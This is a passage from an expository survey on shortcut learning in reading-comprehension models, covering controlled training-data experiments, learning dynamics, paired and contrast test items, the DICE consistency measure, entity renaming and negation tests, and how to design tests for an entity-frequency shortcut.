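The tests described so far check a finished model for signs of a shortcut. Researchers can also control the training data, for example by changing how many training questions a shortcut can solve, and see how the model changes. This gives better evidence about what causes a model to learn the shortcut. Testing the model at intervals during training also shows what it learns first.

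### Two versions of every question

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two datasets from SQuAD. Each entry has a shortcut version that a simple rule can solve and a challenging version that requires recognising a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by machine-translating English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

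Lai and colleagues built one dataset to study type matching. They took questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", paraphrased them, and kept those that shared at most 25% of their content words with the answer sentence. Each question has a challenging version with the full passage and a shortcut version, from which they deleted the other sentences that contain an entity of the type asked for. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the full passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about 1501, so a rule that looks for a date finds the right one.

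The other dataset is about word matching. It uses questions that share at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, and adds a paraphrase of that sentence. The challenging version of each passage contains only the paraphrase, while the shortcut version contains both sentences. For the question "Why do these defections occur?", the challenging passage says that economic or financial factors cause most of "these errors". The shortcut passage also has the original sentence, which includes the words "these defections occur".

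The datasets have 7,072 and 8,514 entries. Lai and colleagues checked 20 entries from each, a total of 80 questions, and found 76 answerable. Six of the 36 answerable challenging versions did not require the paraphrase after all.

BiDAF and BERT both got worse on the challenging test questions in both datasets as the share of shortcut versions in their training data rose from 0% to 90%. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging type-matching questions fell from 69 to 55, while its score on the shortcut versions changed little.

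Lai and colleagues conclude that shortcut questions make it harder for models to learn to recognise paraphrases. But when 90% of the 6,306 training questions are shortcut versions, only about 630 challenging ones remain. Lai and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on those 630 alone. It might also score about 55, in which case the shortcut questions did harm only by replacing more useful ones.

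Guessing also complicates the type-matching results. Both models did much better on the shortcut versions even when trained without any, probably because they could pick a date at random when the passage had two. Lai and colleagues therefore made a variant that replaced the entities in the challenging passages with random people, times and places, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". With this variant, the gap between the two versions almost disappeared for models trained only on challenging questions, and it grew as the share of shortcut versions in the training data rose. This is better evidence that the training mixture determines how much a model relies on type matching.

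### Shortcut questions are easier and come first

Lai and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways, using BERT and 1,000 entries from each dataset. They first counted training steps, each of which updates the model on a small batch of questions. On the type-matching dataset, BERT reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps when trained on the shortcut versions and 350 when trained on the challenging ones.

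For the other measure, the researchers limited how much information the model could use. BERT's last layer represents each word with 768 numbers, and they blocked some of these before the model chose its answer. The model could reach 91% F1 on the shortcut versions with 96 numbers left, but it needed 384 to do as well on the challenging ones.

These measures show that the shortcut versions are easier, but not that BERT used the shortcut to solve them. In the type-matching dataset, the shortcut versions have shorter passages with fewer candidate answers. In the word-matching dataset, they contain the answer twice, and either place counts as correct. These differences would also help a model that answers by understanding the passage.

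When Lai and colleagues trained models on mixtures of shortcut and challenging questions, the score on the shortcut versions always rose first. With 90% shortcut versions, BiDAF reached about 85 F1 on them within roughly 300 steps, and its score on the challenging type-matching questions then hardly changed for another 800 steps. With 10% shortcut versions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and fell to 24 as the challenging score rose above 60. Across the eight combinations of model, dataset and mixture, the gap shrank slightly after its peak in four and stayed about the same in the others. The evidence that models learn shortcut questions first is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they later abandon the shortcut.

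### Which shortcut do models prefer?

Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that each of three shortcuts can solve: answer position, word matching and type matching. They then tested the models on questions that only one of these shortcuts solves. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models scored highest throughout training on questions that only answer position solves. They also did better on questions that only word matching or only type matching solves than on questions that none of the three solves, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

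Ko and colleagues had already found a strong preference for position when they trained BERT only on the SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 85.8 F1 on test questions of the same kind and 12.1 on the rest. Its overall score was 37.5, compared with 85.1 for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. Cutting each training passage down to its first sentence raised the overall score to 81.2, so the questions themselves were not the problem.

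Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length, a quantity from information theory, to measure how easy each shortcut is to learn. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same passages and questions, but only Ana has the answers, and she wants to send them to Ben in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that assigns probability p to the right answer, sending that answer takes about −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/100 takes about 6.6.

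Ana sends the answers in blocks. For the first block there is no trained model, so all possible answers are equally probable and each one costs a lot. After every block, Ana and Ben train the same model from scratch on all the answers sent so far, and use it for the next block. The description length is the total cost,

L = Σ −log₂ p(answer | passage, question), summing over all questions,

where p comes from the model trained on the earlier blocks. If the answers are easy to learn, the later blocks cost little and L is small. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, compare it to the area under the curve of a model's error during training.

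Shinoda and colleagues computed L on questions that only one of the shortcuts solves, using 1,400 questions per shortcut for SQuAD and 4,000 for Natural Questions. The table gives the results in thousands of bits.

| Only shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
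| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The position shortcut is clearly the easiest to learn on Natural Questions, where BERT needs about 1.6 bits per question with it and 3.1 with word matching. On SQuAD, the difference is small for BERT, and RoBERTa learns word matching more easily than position. Like Lai and colleagues' measures, L describes how easily a model learns a set of questions by any method, including reading.

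### How many counterexamples does it take?

Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples, which are questions the shortcut doesn't solve. They tested three shortcuts, based on answer position, word matching and type matching. When the training set had no anti-shortcut examples, BERT did much better on the questions each shortcut solves than on the rest. For position, this gap closed when 70% of the training questions had their answer outside the first sentence. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every share.

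This helps to explain why Mikula and colleagues found no gap for answer position in models trained on SQuAD. About 68% of SQuAD's training answers are outside the first sentence, almost exactly the share at which the gap closed in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on all of SQuAD, it scored 88.7 F1 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others. Models therefore hardly learn the answer-position shortcut from ordinary SQuAD training, although it is the one they pick up most readily in these experiments.

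Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples, and that changing the mixture is not enough to remove the other two. But as with the split test sets, some of the remaining gap may come only from question difficulty. Extra candidates of the right type make a question harder even for a model that never uses the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues found what looks like the opposite relationship. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check for a 2, which always gave the right label in the original training data. They then replaced some of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but had the other label.

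The network needed more counterexamples to avoid the shortcut, which was to check for a 2, when the true rule was much harder to detect. When the true rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors with only 0.1% counterexamples. When the true rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which had a description length about a thousand times that of the shortcut, the network often failed even when counterexamples were common.

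The two results may be compatible, because Lovering and colleagues measured errors on counterexamples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for the point where two groups of questions have equal scores. That point also depends on how hard the groups are to read. Whether the answer is in the first sentence probably makes little difference to a careful reader, so the score gap between questions answered there and questions answered later can close completely.

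### Frequency in training text, then position, then the right method

Chan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on how language models learn to compare entities. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data was mostly ordinary text, plus sentences that correctly state which of two countries is larger.

At regular intervals, they tested each model on pairs of countries and fitted a formula to predict its choices:

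P(model chooses the first country) = σ(w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂) + b).

n₁ and n₂ are how many times the two countries have appeared in the training text so far, v₁ and v₂ are their true areas, and b is a fixed preference for the country named first or last. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. Chan and colleagues then removed each term in turn and checked how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

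At first, the models mostly chose the country they had seen more often in training. This preference peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, however many comparison sentences the text contained. What happened next did depend on their number:

| Comparison sentences, share of training text | Preference for a position | Correct method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
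| 0.1% | Brief | Appears around step 2,500 |
| 1% | None | Appears within 1,000 steps |

Chan and colleagues describe a critical density of task data, below which the model never learns the task. The threshold lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, but it may depend on the length of training. If cutting the comparison sentences to a tenth made learning ten times slower, a model trained at 0.01% would learn the correct method around step 25,000, but training stopped at step 7,560.

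In a separate run with 1% comparison sentences, Chan and colleagues left out 20% of the country pairs. The true areas became about as important for predicting the model's choices on those pairs as on the others, so the correct method was not just memorisation.

They also changed how often countries appear in the training text. In ordinary text, a few countries are very common and most are rare. When they trained models on text selected to mention countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent countries was much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the preference, although the selected text also differs in subject matter. Models trained on ordinary text still had some of the preference late in training, when they were more accurate if the right answer was the more frequent country.

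In all of these experiments, "frequency" means frequency in the training text. Chan and colleagues did not test whether a model counts mentions in its input.

### Counting symbols in the input

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers, the type of network that BERT and most language models use, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The probability of each symbol depended on the symbol before it. These probabilities were set at random for each sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

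In the sequence A C A C A B A C A, the most frequent symbol is A, which occurs five times. But the last symbol is A, and C has followed A three times out of four, so the best prediction for the next symbol is C. The models began by treating all symbols as equally likely. They then predicted according to how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and kept using this method for a long time before switching quite suddenly to the correct one.

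Edelman and colleagues also trained models on sequences where overall counts are useless for prediction. These models learned the correct method much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence, so the counting rule had apparently delayed learning in the other models. This is direct evidence that a transformer can learn to count the symbols in its input and that doing so can slow further learning. However, the task has only two or three symbols and no questions or entities.

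### Why an easy rule can hold back a better one

The same mechanism plausibly underlies all of these experiments. Under the usual training objective, each question pushes up the score of its right answer with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Once an easy rule has made the model confident in the right answer, the question has little further effect on training.

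Suppose a model has learned type matching and trains on 100 of Lai and colleagues' questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 on shortcut versions and 0.5 on challenging ones, where type matching leaves two candidates. Each question pushes the model to change in proportion to 1 minus that probability. If 90 of the questions are shortcut versions, the total push is 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.8. If only 10 are, it is 10 × 0.02 + 90 × 0.5 = 45.2, so the training pressure toward a better method is nearly seven times as large.

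*Gradient Starvation* (2020) makes this argument mathematically. For a simplified network with two features, it proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the trained network uses the weaker one. It also describes a network trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When horizontal position alone could separate the groups, the network did not use vertical position, even after longer training. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position no longer separated them all, the network used both.

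The mechanism predicts that a shortcut will last when it is right on nearly every training question. Entity frequency is not that reliable in the datasets discussed here. On CNN, the maximum frequency rule is wrong on about two thirds of the questions, so a model that followed it would still have many errors to learn from. Such a model might well start by choosing the most frequent entity and later do so only on questions it can't answer another way.

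### From artificial data to ordinary training

Models learn in a similar order in quite different tasks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits relied first on colour, a shortcut, and only later on shape. But it is less clear whether models drop shortcuts when they train on ordinary reading data.

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested whether models rely on word overlap. They trained models on SQuAD 2.0 and had people reword 365 of its questions so that most of each question's words also appeared in the passage. About half of these questions were unanswerable, but a model that relies on overlap will treat them all as answerable. The table gives accuracy on the answerable questions minus accuracy on the unanswerable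 ones for models trained in the usual way to pick a span.

| Model | Difference after one pass through the data | Difference after six passes |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small | 42.0 | 26.0 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 11.2 | 13.8 |

Longer training reduced the difference for ELECTRA but not for RoBERTa, whose small increases amount to a few questions. Longer training had a far larger effect on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT's difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points. Larger models generally relied less on overlap in both tasks.

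More recent training methods don't remove the problem either. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a dataset of stories about what characters believe. The dataset contained many shortcuts, and the models mainly learned those, whether they were trained on worked answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

None of these experiments varied how often the passage mentions the right entity. The closest result from real passages still comes from Dasigi and colleagues, whose BERT model learned to name the most frequent entity when trained without questions. Shinoda and colleagues' method would also work for this shortcut. One could train models on CNN questions, varying the share whose answer is the most frequent entity, and test them on questions whose answer is a different entity.

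## Paired test items that a shortcut cannot both answer

Researchers can also change the test questions without changing the model's training. Paired instances are two nearly identical test items with different right answers. Because the items share almost all their words, a shortcut usually gives the same answer to both and so gets at most one right. Jia and Liang's added sentences, by contrast, leave the right answer unchanged.

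The clinic passage needs only a new ending:

> Maria Lopez founded the clinic in 1990. Lopez hired two surgeons, and Lopez ran the wards herself. In 2003 the board considered replacing her with Daniel Cho but kept her.

The question is still "Who headed the clinic after 2003?", but the correct answer changes from Cho to Lopez. Both versions name Lopez three times and Cho once. If pronouns are counted, Lopez's mentions rise from five to six. The entity-frequency rule gives Lopez both times, which is wrong for the original and right for the changed version.

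A model that searches for "2003" and returns the name in that sentence answers Cho both times, so it gets the changed version wrong. Checking which item a model got wrong therefore helps identify its shortcut, but this pair can't separate the most-frequent-entity rule from the answer-position shortcut, because both give Lopez twice.

### What pairs add to accuracy

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which a model answers both items correctly. Suppose a model follows a rule on a share s of the pairs and reads correctly on the rest, and the rule's answer is right for one item of each pair. The model then gets one item right in the pairs where it follows the rule and two in the others, so

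accuracy = [s × 1 + (1 − s) × 2] / 2 = 1 − s/2,

consistency = 1 − s.

If the model uses the rule on 20% of the pairs and answers both items correctly in the rest, its accuracy is 90% and its consistency is 80%. Accuracy is higher because the rule gets one item right in each pair, and consistency counts only pairs with both items right.

A model can have a consistency of about 80% without using a shortcut. If it made random mistakes on 10% of the items, its consistency would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The two cases are easier to tell apart at lower accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the rule-following model has a consistency of 20%, while the model with random mistakes has 36%. A consistency score well below the product of the accuracies on the two items therefore suggests that the model often gives the same answer twice.

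The difference between scoring single answers and scoring pairs is clearest with true-or-false questions. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes a test in which a language model receives a whole novel and one claim about it. Each true claim has a nearly identical false partner, and a pair counts only if the model judges both claims correctly. A model that always answered "true" would judge about half the claims correctly but get no pairs, and random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs. The best of ten models, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs.

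### A measure that ignores unfamiliar text

A model can also fail a pair because the text is unlike anything in its training data. A model trained on Wikipedia may never have had to compare the distances of two football goals, for instance. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, therefore proposed a measure called DICE, short for domain independent consistency evaluation. It counts only pairs whose original item the model answered correctly. The simplest form appears in a later study by the same researchers, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*:

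DICE = pairs with both items right / pairs with the original item right.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 pairs and gets 80 originals right, 70 changed items right, and both right in 52 pairs. Its consistency is 52/100 = 0.52 and its DICE score is 52/80 = 0.65. It got only the original right in 28 pairs, only the changed item right in 18, and neither right in 2. DICE leaves out the 20 pairs in which the model got the original wrong. If mistakes on the two items were independent, the model would have gotten both right in about 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 pairs, slightly more than it did.

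DICE works well for shortcuts that give the right answer to the original question, but it can miss the entity-frequency shortcut completely. Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs like the one about the clinic, and it follows the frequency rule on 20 of them and reads the other 80 correctly. It gets those 20 originals wrong, because the answer is Cho and the rule gives Lopez. DICE leaves out pairs whose original the model gets wrong, so the score is 80/80 = 1, although consistency is only 0.8. If the version in which the board keeps Lopez were the original, the same model would get all 100 originals right and its DICE score would be 0.8. A researcher who wants to detect this shortcut with DICE should therefore start from questions whose answer is the most frequent entity.

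### Inserting a word that changes the meaning

Schlegel and colleagues wrote a program that generates reports of imaginary football matches. In one, Naomi Daniel "curled in a goal from 26 metres away" and Amanda Collins then scored from 23 metres. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Daniel. If Daniel only "almost curled in" the goal, the answer becomes Collins. They call such changes semantics-altering modifications and used six kinds, each of which adds between one and four words:

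| Kind of change | Replacement for "curled in" |
|---|---|
| Modal negation | couldn't curl in |
| Adverbial modification | almost curled in |
| Implicit negation | was prevented from curling in |
| Explicit negation | didn't succeed in curling in |
| Polarity-reversing expression | lacked the nerve to curl in |
| Negated polarity-preserving expression | wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in |

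The test has 4,200 original reports, each with a changed version and a control version. The control leaves out the changed sentence, so its answer is also Collins. In this study, DICE counts only cases where the model got both the original and the control right. In those cases the model can evidently handle the question and find either name, so a mistake on the changed version probably comes from the inserted words.

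Schlegel and colleagues trained 12 models on each of four datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, HotpotQA (whose questions draw on several paragraphs) and DROP (whose questions involve counting, sorting and arithmetic). The table shows five of the models. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | DICE after training on SQuAD (%) | DICE, average of four datasets (%) |
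|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 12 | 11 |
| BERT-Base | 84.9 | 13 | 13 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 93.3 | 16 | 18 |
| T5-Large | 93.1 | 21 | 20 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 94.4 | 29 | 27 |

The average over all models and datasets was 19%, and the best single result was 40%. Picking a name or number at random gets 5%. People answered 87 of 100 changed items correctly, so the inserted words do not make the reports hard to understand.

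When a model got the original and the control right but failed the changed version, it repeated the original answer 82% of the time. The reports contain about 11 different names on average, so many other wrong answers were available. These models apparently ignored the inserted words. Schlegel and colleagues suggest a rule that would produce this error, which is to select the name next to the largest number and the word "goal".

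The training data rarely requires models to account for words such as "almost". These words occur in 5% of SQuAD's training passages and 22% of NewsQA's, so the models had seen them. But when Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions from the four datasets where such a word appeared near the answer, the word changed the answer in only one. In 4% of cases, the marked answer did not account for the word.

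Unfamiliar text does not seem to explain the low scores. In the later study, Schlegel and colleagues added 1,000 unchanged football reports to RoBERTa-Base's SQuAD training, and its DICE score went from 11% to 9%. Adding 1,000 changed reports instead raised the score to 92%, but training on such items seems to teach a new shortcut. A model trained on a mixture of original and changed reports learned to skip any sentence containing a word like "almost". It scored 94% on reports changed with such words, but got nearly every item wrong when "almost" did not affect the answer, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away".

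### Items that experts edit by hand

A program that generates football reports can produce thousands of pairs, but they all concern the same few events. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers instead edited existing test items from ten datasets, usually ones they had helped to make. They made small changes that usually alter the right answer, and they did not look at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the items to one model's weaknesses. An original item and its edited versions together form a contrast set.

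One example from Quoref describes Matt Helm, a secret agent assigned to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". Inserting "even though he is" before "armed" changes who has the gadgets from Helm to Tung-Tze. Each name occurs as often in the edited version as in the original.

The table shows results for three reading datasets, scored by F1 for DROP and Quoref and by exact match for ROPES. ROPES questions require applying a passage about causes and effects, such as what makes plants grow, to a new situation. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which every answer, including the one to the original, has an F1 above 0.8. The last column is a rough estimate of what consistency would be if mistakes were random. It is the original score times the edited score raised to the power of the average number of edited items per set (1.5 for DROP, 1.7 for Quoref and 1 for ROPES).

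| Dataset | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Consistency with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN (built on BERT) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 31 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 26 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 16 |

The models' consistency is no lower than their accuracy would lead one to expect, although Gardner and colleagues emphasise how low it is. A model that repeated its answers would tend to fall below the last column, and all three models are slightly above it. They could still be using shortcuts, because some passages are easier than others, and this variation makes a model more likely to get a whole set right. Most of the evidence for shortcuts here comes from the lower scores on edited items.

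Part of that drop may occur because the edited items are harder. Researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 items from some of the datasets, both before and after editing. On Quoref, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, or 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for XLNet. On ROPES, it fell by 3 points, compared with 15.2 for RoBERTa. The evidence that the model relied on something other than reading is therefore stronger for ROPES than for Quoref.

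The DROP results also depend on the kind of edit. In a sample of 100 edited items, MTMSN scored 67.5 F1 when the edit added a step of reasoning, 53.2 when it reversed part of the question (from "shortest" to "longest", for example) and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The high score on questions with an added step is surprising, since those questions should be harder for a careful reader. Gardner and colleagues point out that DROP's questions usually mention events in the same order as the passage, so a model could have learned to rely on that order.

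### Renaming the answer

Another way to make a pair is to rename the answer wherever it occurs. If "Daniel Cho" becomes "Daniel Marx" throughout the clinic passage, the right answer becomes Daniel Marx. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a program to do this for answers that were people, organisations or places. The program took new names from other answers in the same test set, from databases of real names, or from random letters. The table gives BERT's exact match on the questions the program could change.

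| Dataset | Original | Other answers' names | Database names | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

On SQuAD and Natural Questions, BERT loses only about two or three points when names are replaced with other real names. Some of this loss may come from faulty replacements. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA items with renamed people and found faulty replacements in four.

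The losses on SearchQA and TriviaQA are much larger. The makers of those datasets matched each question with text that contains the answer, without checking that the text supports it. Yan and colleagues think this teaches a model to link particular names to particular questions, such as assuming that Jack Higgins is the author whenever a question asks for one. But the test items have the same problem, so if a passage never states who wrote the book, renaming Higgins removes the only clue and a careful reader would also fail.

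In experiments on mention counts, a preference for familiar names could look like a preference for frequently mentioned ones. Yan and colleagues also report some reassuring results on this point. When they used American first names on TriviaQA, popularity hardly affected SpanBERT, a version of BERT that learns to fill in hidden stretches of text. It scored 73.0% with the more popular names and 72.7% with the less popular ones. National origin mattered more, at least for BERT, which scored 54.6% on TriviaQA with American names and 44.8% with Chinese names in Latin letters. Experimenters should therefore avoid giving the frequent entity an American name and the rare one a Chinese name.

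Current language models are still sensitive to names. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Natural Questions passages with versions that replace the answer with another entity of the same type. Six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 76.0 F1 on the ordinary passages and 56.9 on the changed ones. This 19-point drop far exceeds BERT's loss of two or three points in exact match, although the two studies used different items. Unlike BERT, these models write their answers, so they can give a name they remember from training even when the passage no longer contains it.

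Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by checking whether the passage contained the model's answer and generating a new answer if it did not. This raised the score to 65.2 on the changed passages and 78.2 on ordinary passages. The check would not catch the entity-frequency shortcut, because the most frequent entity is always in the passage.

Renaming also lowers scores on questions that require some interpretation. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about scenes in which characters are insincerely polite. Consistently replacing the characters' names in 508 items lowered the accuracy of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, by 3.5 to 9.7 points. The relationships and dialogue stayed the same, so the models had apparently used what they knew about the characters. The models were run without step-by-step reasoning, and the drop might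 have been smaller with it.

### Paired tests of negation in current models

Most of the recent paired tests concern negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted words such as "not" into questions, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". Like DICE, their measure includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. When those questions were negated, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The range across all eight models was 37% to 71%.

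The six open models in the study were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge of the answer to exclude it. However, few people would ask for a city that is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The questions also test factual recall, logic and images, so we can learn little from the results about how the models select an answer from a passage.

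CondaQA is closer to a reading test. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) says that online workers edited Wikipedia passages containing a negation by paraphrasing the passage, changing which part of the sentence the negation applied to, or removing the negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered 58.9% of the questions correctly, but was right on all four versions of a passage in only 14.8% of groups. If mistakes were independent across versions, that figure would be about 0.589⁴, or 12%, so the low result is again what one would expect from the model's accuracy.

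The model was right about both the original and the paraphrase in 62.5% of cases, but about both the original and the version with a different scope in only 30.1%. Random mistakes would give about 35% for either pair. A model that tended to give the same answer whatever the edit would do well on paraphrases, which keep the right answer, and badly on edits that change it. Tan and Blanco tested only small models, so these figures do not show how well the strongest current models would do.

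Larger models can answer nearly every question correctly in one wording and still make many mistakes when the questions are reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) presents 350 groups of logic questions, each with several rewordings, including some with a double negation. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, but they were consistent across only 86.6% and 60.3% of the groups, respectively. Letting the smaller model reason before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%. A single mistake makes the whole group count as a failure, so these scores are not comparable with scores for pairs.

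### Which pairs bear on entity frequency

A pair of test items can expose the entity-frequency shortcut only if the same entity is clearly the most frequent in both versions but is the right answer in only one. Keeping the mention counts fixed is not enough, as the table shows. The table's counts exclude pronouns.

| Pair | Mention counts | Can the frequency rule get both right? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic passage with a new ending | Fixed | No |
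| Football reports with inserted words | Fixed | No, but most names probably tie |
| Quoref, edited question | Fixed | No, if the answers are different people |
| Quoref, edited passage | Sometimes change | Depends on the edit |
| Renamed answer | Fixed, under a new name | Yes |

Renaming an entity throughout a passage does not expose the most-frequent-entity rule, because the new name appears as often as the old one did. If "Winfrey" replaces all three mentions of Lopez, the rule gives the correct answer to "Who founded the clinic?" both before the change (Lopez) and after it (Winfrey). A model that only counted names would therefore look perfectly robust to renaming. The passages that Lee and colleagues used have the same limitation wherever the new entity replaces every mention of the old one.

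The edits to the football reports change the answer but not how often each name occurs. However, the reports average about 11 different names in six sentences, so most names probably occur only once, and the frequency rule would then not clearly pick out one name. The models tended to repeat the original answer, which is good evidence that they ignored words like "almost", but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether they counted names.

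Some of the Quoref edits come closest to a direct test. One kind changes a question about a person into a question about that person's father and leaves the passage unchanged, so the most frequent person cannot be the correct answer to both questions. Other edits add sentences, which may name people again, or replace an entity with a "less frequent" one. Gardner and colleagues do not specify whether this means less frequent in the passage or in general. They give only a combined score for all the Quoref edits and do not report how often XLNet named the most frequent person in both versions.

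## Changing how often a wrong answer is mentioned

The most direct test of the entity-frequency shortcut is to add harmless sentences that name a wrong entity, keeping the question, the evidence and the right answer the same, and check whether the model switches to that entity. This differs from paired items, which change the right answer and usually leave the mention counts alone.

In the clinic passage, Daniel Cho is the answer to "Who headed the clinic after 2003?" An experimenter could add this after the second sentence:

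> Lopez was born in Lima. Lopez had three brothers. Lopez played the violin.

The passage now names Lopez six times instead of three, and still names Cho once. The new sentences give no information about who headed the clinic. If a model changes its answer from Cho to Lopez, the higher count is a likely cause.

A model that strictly followed the rule would answer Lopez both times, because her name was already the most frequent. To detect such a model, the experimenter has to start with a passage that names the two people equally often.

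The original passage is better suited to models that weigh the count against other evidence. Suppose a model adds up scores over mentions, as the Attention Sum Reader does, and gives 0.07 to each mention of Lopez and 0.30 to the single mention of Cho. With three mentions, Lopez gets 0.21 and the model answers Cho. With five, she gets 0.35 and the model answers Lopez. Adding mentions of Lopez one sentence at a time therefore shows how many it takes to outweigh the other evidence.

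The original passage should already mention the wrong entity. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give a higher probability to words that have appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Adding three mentions to a passage that had none would mix this effect with the effect of the count.

The added sentences also must not support the wrong answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested whether 31 models would choose a country's real capital, which they had learned in training, or a false one given in the prompt. Replacing the one-line false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false capital in every model, by a median of 0.19. The longer passage may well repeat the false capital, but it also elaborates on the claim, so the result is weak evidence that models count mentions.

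### Controls for length, position and type

Adding three sentences about Lopez also makes the passage longer and gives the model more text about her. Each of these changes needs its own control, which adds the same number of words in the same place.

| Added sentences | Times the passage names Lopez | What a switch to Lopez would point to |
|---|---|---|
| "Lopez was born in Lima. Lopez had..." | 6 | Her mention count, or any cause below |
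| "The garden had a fountain. The walls were..." | 3 | Extra length |
| "Lima lies near the coast. Lima has..." | 3 | Repetition of any name, even one that cannot answer "who" |
| "She was born in Lima. She had..." | 3 | More text about Lopez, without her name |

If a model switches to Lopez clearly more often with the top-row sentences than with any of the others, the best explanation is the number of times her name appears.

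Studies of distracting text often don't control for length. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave nanochat, a small language model, a passage containing the answer along with irrelevant passages of 200 words each. When the answer passage was furthest from the question, accuracy on Natural Questions was 44.7% with one irrelevant passage and 37.8% with four. But using four irrelevant passages instead of one also added 600 words, which could explain some of the drop.

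*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) has a better design, with two versions of each text at the same total length. One version states the facts about an entity three times, and the other states them once and then describes a similar entity. However, the wrong answer choices never came from the description of the similar entity, so the test could not show whether a reader had confused the two entities. In a test of mention counts, the repeated entity has to be an answer the model can give.

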